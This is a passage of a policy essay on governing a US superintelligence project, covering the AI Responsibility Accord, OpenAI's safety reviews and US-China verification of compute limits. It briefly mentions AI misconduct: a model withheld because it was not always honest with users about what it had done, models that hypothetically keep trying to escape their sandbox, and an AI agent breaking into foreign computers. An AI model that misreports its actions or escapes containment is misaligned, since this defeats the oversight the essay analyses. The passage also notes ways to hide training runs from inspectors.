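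In early December the companies agreed with the president's task force to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date to review compliance.

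The task force has no power to refuse a run either. Its charter reportedly asks it to study whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The report due in February must also cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, CNA reported. The commission has often treated companies' false claims about privacy or security as deception. It might treat false claims of following the Accord the same way, but that would not make anyone follow the Accord.

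OpenAI has gone furthest towards safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, it said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was not always honest with users about what it had done. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wasn't sure that OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if the company carried it out in full.

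OpenAI still judges its own safety cases. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but no outsider can block them. Around the end of November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers accept common limits on capability and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. For the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits. It wanted to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although its chief scientist admitted that perplexity figures are hard to compare across laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

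| What a mission would need | Closest arrangement in late 2026 | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| A board that can refuse a run | Company board committees, under the Accord | No |
| Specialised audit | Auditors hired by the companies, under the Accord; safety audits in Illinois | Only in Illinois |
| Risk estimates from a separate team | A risk study for the task force | No |
| A rule for stopping a run | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | No |
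| A safety case before each stage | OpenAI's safety reviews | No |
| Prompt reports to the government | State laws on serious incidents; federal procedures in preparation | Only the state laws |

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) shows that almost all binding rules on AI companies come from the states. It describes Illinois's audit requirement and a new California process for validating AI auditors, and notes that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management and outside evaluation. But states generally can't regulate the federal government unless Congress lets them. A federally run laboratory could escape the binding rules that now apply to companies, unless Congress wrote equivalent ones into the law that created it.

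A mission would have a legal advantage over the Accord, because Congress could set one standard for a merged project without raising antitrust concerns. In the Accord, the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warned could raise such concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### Whether a government that wants to win would listen

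One objection is that a president who wants to win will override any board, and recent events support it. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a reason, although the law lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as the grounds for removal. Hastings-Woodhouse had taken the commission's binding powers as her closest model. Five months earlier Trump had dismissed inspectors general. A president who didn't want to break the law could wait for vacancies and appoint people who agreed with him.

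Congress could make an override harder by requiring the board's approval before a run begins, instead of giving the board a veto. If the board had only a veto, a president could free the mission to proceed by dismissing its members. If every run needed four votes in favour, dismissing two of the five members would halt the mission until the Senate confirmed replacements. Congress could also forbid spending on any run that lacked approval. Federal employees who knowingly violate such a ban commit a crime, though they are almost never prosecuted. A president willing to ignore the law could still go ahead, but he would need help from many people who could refuse or resign, as Bush found in 2004.

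Most failures don't begin with a president who knows the danger and goes ahead anyway. OpenAI's staff, for instance, misjudged the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. The reporting rules, auditors and safety cases are meant to guard against mistakes like this. A president who wanted to win would have good reason to accept them, because he can't use an AI he doesn't control.

This answer is weakest when the evidence is unclear and China seems close. The president would be weighing a risk his experts dispute against a defeat his intelligence agencies think likely, and would probably want the run to continue. A board with binding power could delay him for a few weeks, which might be long enough to settle a technical question. It could hardly delay him for a year while China caught up, unless he had some assurance that China had stopped too.

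## What a safe mission would need between states

Suppose an American mission is eight months ahead of China, and its safety board wants to pause for a year to find out why its models keep trying to escape. The United States would end the year four months behind if China carried on, but would keep its eight-month lead if China paused too. Before it voted, the board would want to know what was happening in Chinese data centres, and Chinese officials would want to know the same about American ones. An agreement to pause would therefore need verification, a way for each state to check that the other is complying.

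### What inspectors could check

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to check, because frontier training runs need many specialised chips, which fill buildings and draw electricity. The run for Grok 4, the largest that Epoch AI lists, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a country would need about 145,000 of them to repeat the run in 100 days, or 40,000 to do it in a year. With the same power per chip as the largest American site, the faster run would draw about 90 megawatts and the slower one about 25, which is not unusual for a commercial data centre.

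| Method | What it would show | How ready it was in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing power a country has | Companies keep sales records, but the two countries share no register |
| Satellite images and power use | Where the large sites are and how busy they look | Usable now, without the other side's permission |
| Data-centre inspections | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | Technically simple, but no agreement admits inspectors |
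| Training records | What the chips computed | Mostly still research |

Inspectors could count chips by recording what each factory makes and following it to a data centre. They did something similar under the 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles. American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk checking what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But chips are far easier to hide than missiles. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing in December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". A count based on Nvidia's sales would also miss Chinese-made chips. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek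 is reportedly using Huawei's.

A small error in the chip count could hide a large project. If a country had the equivalent of five million H100s and 3% went uncounted, those 150,000 chips could repeat the Grok 4 training run in 100 days. If efficiency triples every year, about 5,400 chips could train an equally capable model three years later.

Satellite images show large data centres, their cooling equipment and their power lines, and Epoch AI already uses such images to estimate the size of American sites. They are less useful for finding a project spread over many ordinary buildings, and they don't show what the chips are doing. Power meters could help detect training runs. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that thousands of chips working on one training run can raise or lower their power use at the same moment, changing a data centre's demand by tens of megawatts.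 A developer that wanted to hide a run could smooth out these swings with batteries.

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips and see whether fast connections link them for training, but they would learn little about undeclared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and checked the material Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings of the same complex.

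Inspectors would learn most about how a developer had used its chips from training records. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of a model's weights during training. The developer would later hand over the history of the run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of it to check that they got the same weights. This would expose forbidden runs on declared chips but not on undeclared ones, and it wouldn't show that a permitted run had produced a safe model. A 2025 survey by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined cheating.

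### How reliable the checks would have to be

Katzke and Futerman argue that treaty verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. They think the United States and China face a trust dilemma, so each needs only enough confidence in the other's restraint to make its own worthwhile. Complying with the treaty for some years would then build more trust.

How much checking this takes depends on how much the two sides trusted each other at the start. Let *r* be the chance, in American eyes, that China is complying before any inspection, and *d* the chance that inspectors would catch a violation. If they find nothing and never raise false alarms, the chance that China is complying rises to

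*r* / [*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)]

In the earlier example where defeat by China was as bad as a disaster, the United States needed to be 80% sure of Chinese restraint. If it is 50% sure before inspections, inspectors must be able to catch at least 75% of violations for a clean inspection to raise its confidence to 80%. If it is 30% sure, they must be able to catch about 89%.

No single method is likely to be that good, but Katzke and Futerman suggest combining several, including satellites, outside auditors, whistleblowers and reporting devices on the chips. Four methods that each had a 30% chance of catching a violation would together have a 76% chance if they failed independently. But they might fail together. For example, a state that put smuggled chips in a tunnel with its own generators would defeat both the chip count and the power meters, and probably the satellites too. The inspectors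 would also have to find the project before it succeeded, perhaps within a single 100-day training run.

### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman's optimism rests on a theory of arms control by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Vaynman and Volpe argued in 2023 that agreements are most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when neither the armed forces nor the economy depends heavily on it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more information unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

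By this test, Katzke and Futerman expect an agreement on AI in general to fail, since armies and businesses use the same general-purpose systems. They think superintelligence is different because building it would require the largest data centres, filled with recognisable AI chips, and no economy can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet.

The argument applies fairly well to a purpose-built government laboratory but poorly to the present industry. Companies train frontier models in commercial data centres, and they can use the same chips to serve customers when a training run ends. The first model to reach superintelligence might look from outside like the next version of a commercial product. A government also can't treat these sites as separate from the economy, because four technology firms are spending about 2.4% of GDP on data centres and other investment.

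Current methods of improving models make it harder to distinguish AI development from ordinary use. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model on practice tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers' questions. An intelligence explosion might involve millions of copies of a finished model doing research. Their data centre would look like one running chatbots for customers in a satellite image, so inspectors would need to see what the copies were working on.

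Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites, or if better algorithms made large runs unnecessary. Both are plausible, because a rushed mission might have to link existing sites and algorithms are still becoming more efficient.

A national mission could be easier to monitor than the companies it replaced if the government kept its training separate from commercial and military work. Katzke and Futerman recommend at least keeping training chips away from the chips that run military AI, so that inspectors don't accidentally learn military secrets. But a merger that took over the companies' existing data centres would lose much of this advantage.

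### Showing enough without giving secrets away

Under an arms control agreement, a state must reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but not so much that it becomes easier to attack. For example, inspectors who check that an army has no banned weapons may learn which other weapons it has. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control.

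The most valuable secrets in AI may be methods. At the growth rates used earlier, a rival that learned a year's worth of efficiency gains from training records would catch up by about five months. One careless inspection of those records could therefore erase most of an American lead of four to eight months. Visits to data centres would reveal less about methods but more about power supplies and guards, which would help saboteurs.

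Satellite images avoid the problem, as Katzke and Futerman point out, because they reveal only what the other side can already see. Detailed records would need protection. Inspectors could, for instance, use a sealed computer that repeats part of a training run and reports only whether the run followed the rules. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed similar equipment for nuclear inspections, which could confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without displaying its measurements. They showed that it could work, but never put it into use. Each side had to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the equipment, and that would be at least as hard with AI chips.

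Katzke and Futerman think states would accept some leaks because an agreement on superintelligence would be so valuable. They consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology. This seems right for coarse limits, such as a ban on new data centres above a certain size, which states could largely monitor by satellite. It is less convincing for a rule that allows large data centres but forbids particular kinds of research inside them.

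### Three kinds of agreement

An agreement could let each country keep its own mission, replace the missions with a joint one, or stop them all.

| Arrangement | Who builds | Who can stop it | Who benefits | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate missions under agreed limits | Each country | Each government, at home | Mostly the country that builds | Either side could break out quickly |
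| Joint international project | One shared organisation | Its members, under voting rules | All members | Members would have to share control and secrets |
| Mutual halt | Nobody | Already stopped; members decide when to restart | Everyone, if superintelligence would have been disastrous | It might have to last for decades |

Separate missions would require the least from the two governments. They could agree on a maximum size for training runs, or promise to pause together if either found that a model had escaped its sandbox. But both would keep their chips, staff and methods, so either could break the agreement and train a forbidden model in about 100 days. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted much more warning, so they limited its centrifuges and uranium until it would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. An AI agreement could lengthen the warning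 by limiting how many chips each country could put in one place, but companies also use large clusters of chips for ordinary business.

A joint project would remove the rival that could pull ahead during a pause. The boldest version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. Its members would share the benefits of the advanced AI it developed and forbid such development everywhere else. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to this.

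Two organisations show how the voting might work. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote, publishes its results and does no military work. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave members votes according to their investment, and the American company Comsat began with 61%. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) considers basing an AGI project on that structure. The United States would more readily accept a project in which it could outvote everyone else, but China would have little reason to join. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and later set up its own satellite organisation. A joint project limited to the United States and its allies would likewise leave the race with China in place.

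CERN's openness would be hard for a joint AGI project to copy. CERN's members can publish everything because particle physics gives nobody a decisive military advantage, whereas researchers who returned home from a joint AGI project would know how to build the system. The United States faced this problem with the atomic bomb. In 1946 it proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, neither side gave way, and the talks failed.

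Barnett and Scher, of MIRI, want a mutual halt to AI development. They distinguish the halt from an "off switch", their term for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development whenever governments decide to. A government could support building the off switch without thinking that anyone should use it yet. A halt would last until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue without catastrophe, which Barnett and Scher say could take decades. They concede that a halt would be difficult to set up, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

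The halt's length is the main difficulty. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, the training run that takes 145,000 chips today would take two or three chips after ten years, and no inspector could find those. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly under a halt, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. But governments would still have to restrict research on algorithms, so they would have to police scientists as well as data centres.

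Enforcement is also in dispute. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think fear of such a conflict might be enough, because no informed government would want to build superintelligence if it trusted others not to. That restraint would have to last through decades of elections and successions, and one confident leader could decide that his own engineers had solved the problem.

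### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about limiting its development. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss its risks. In September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, they held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

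US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before their release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

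Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an officer who approves whatever a machine recommends looks much like one who considers the recommendation first.

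Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or when the two countries would negotiate them. The promise departed from Trump's earlier resistance to regulation, though at the summit in Shenzhen he had also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said that cooperation would not affect the competition for AI supremacy and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

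It is not clear whether the November round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, described the round as due that month and proposed that the talks next address what developers must do before releasing a system. No public account of the meeting seems to have appeared by 4 December, and the two governments may have held it quietly or postponed it.

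Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, disputes over chips could easily interrupt it. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. On 4 December China's foreign ministry condemned such controls as a "technological iron curtain". Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

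An alert channel would still be useful. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese computers, a quick warning might stop Chinese officials from treating it as a deliberate attack. But an American board couldn't learn from the channel whether China had paused, and a government can't warn of an incident that its companies haven't reported.

### Preparing for an agreement before deciding to slow down

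The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends developing verification technology now. But in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI, or "pacing", outweigh the harms, especially if governments regulate badly. They also think it unclear how far automated research will speed up AI. They want policies that would be cheap or useful even if that acceleration never came, and that would not disadvantage the more cautious laboratories and countries.

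If slowing became necessary, the first step would be to define the point at which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. Beyond that point, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or into spreading existing AI more quickly. This is milder than a halt but harder for one state to verify in another, because an inspector can tell whether a data centre is running more easily than whether its chips are doing dangerous research or customer service.

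Some of their domestic proposals would also help with an international agreement. They favour laws that make companies disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. American officials could then share this information through the alert channel, though a report that took three days might arrive too late to prevent a misunderstanding.

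Fist and colleagues also want the United States to extend its lead over China, to gain time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations. A lead could help in bargaining, but extending it would also give China more reason to cheat or to refuse inspections that might expose its data centres to sabotage. Verification research doesn't have that drawback. American and Chinese engineers could test sealed inspection devices on small, unimportant training runs long before their governments agreed on what to limit.
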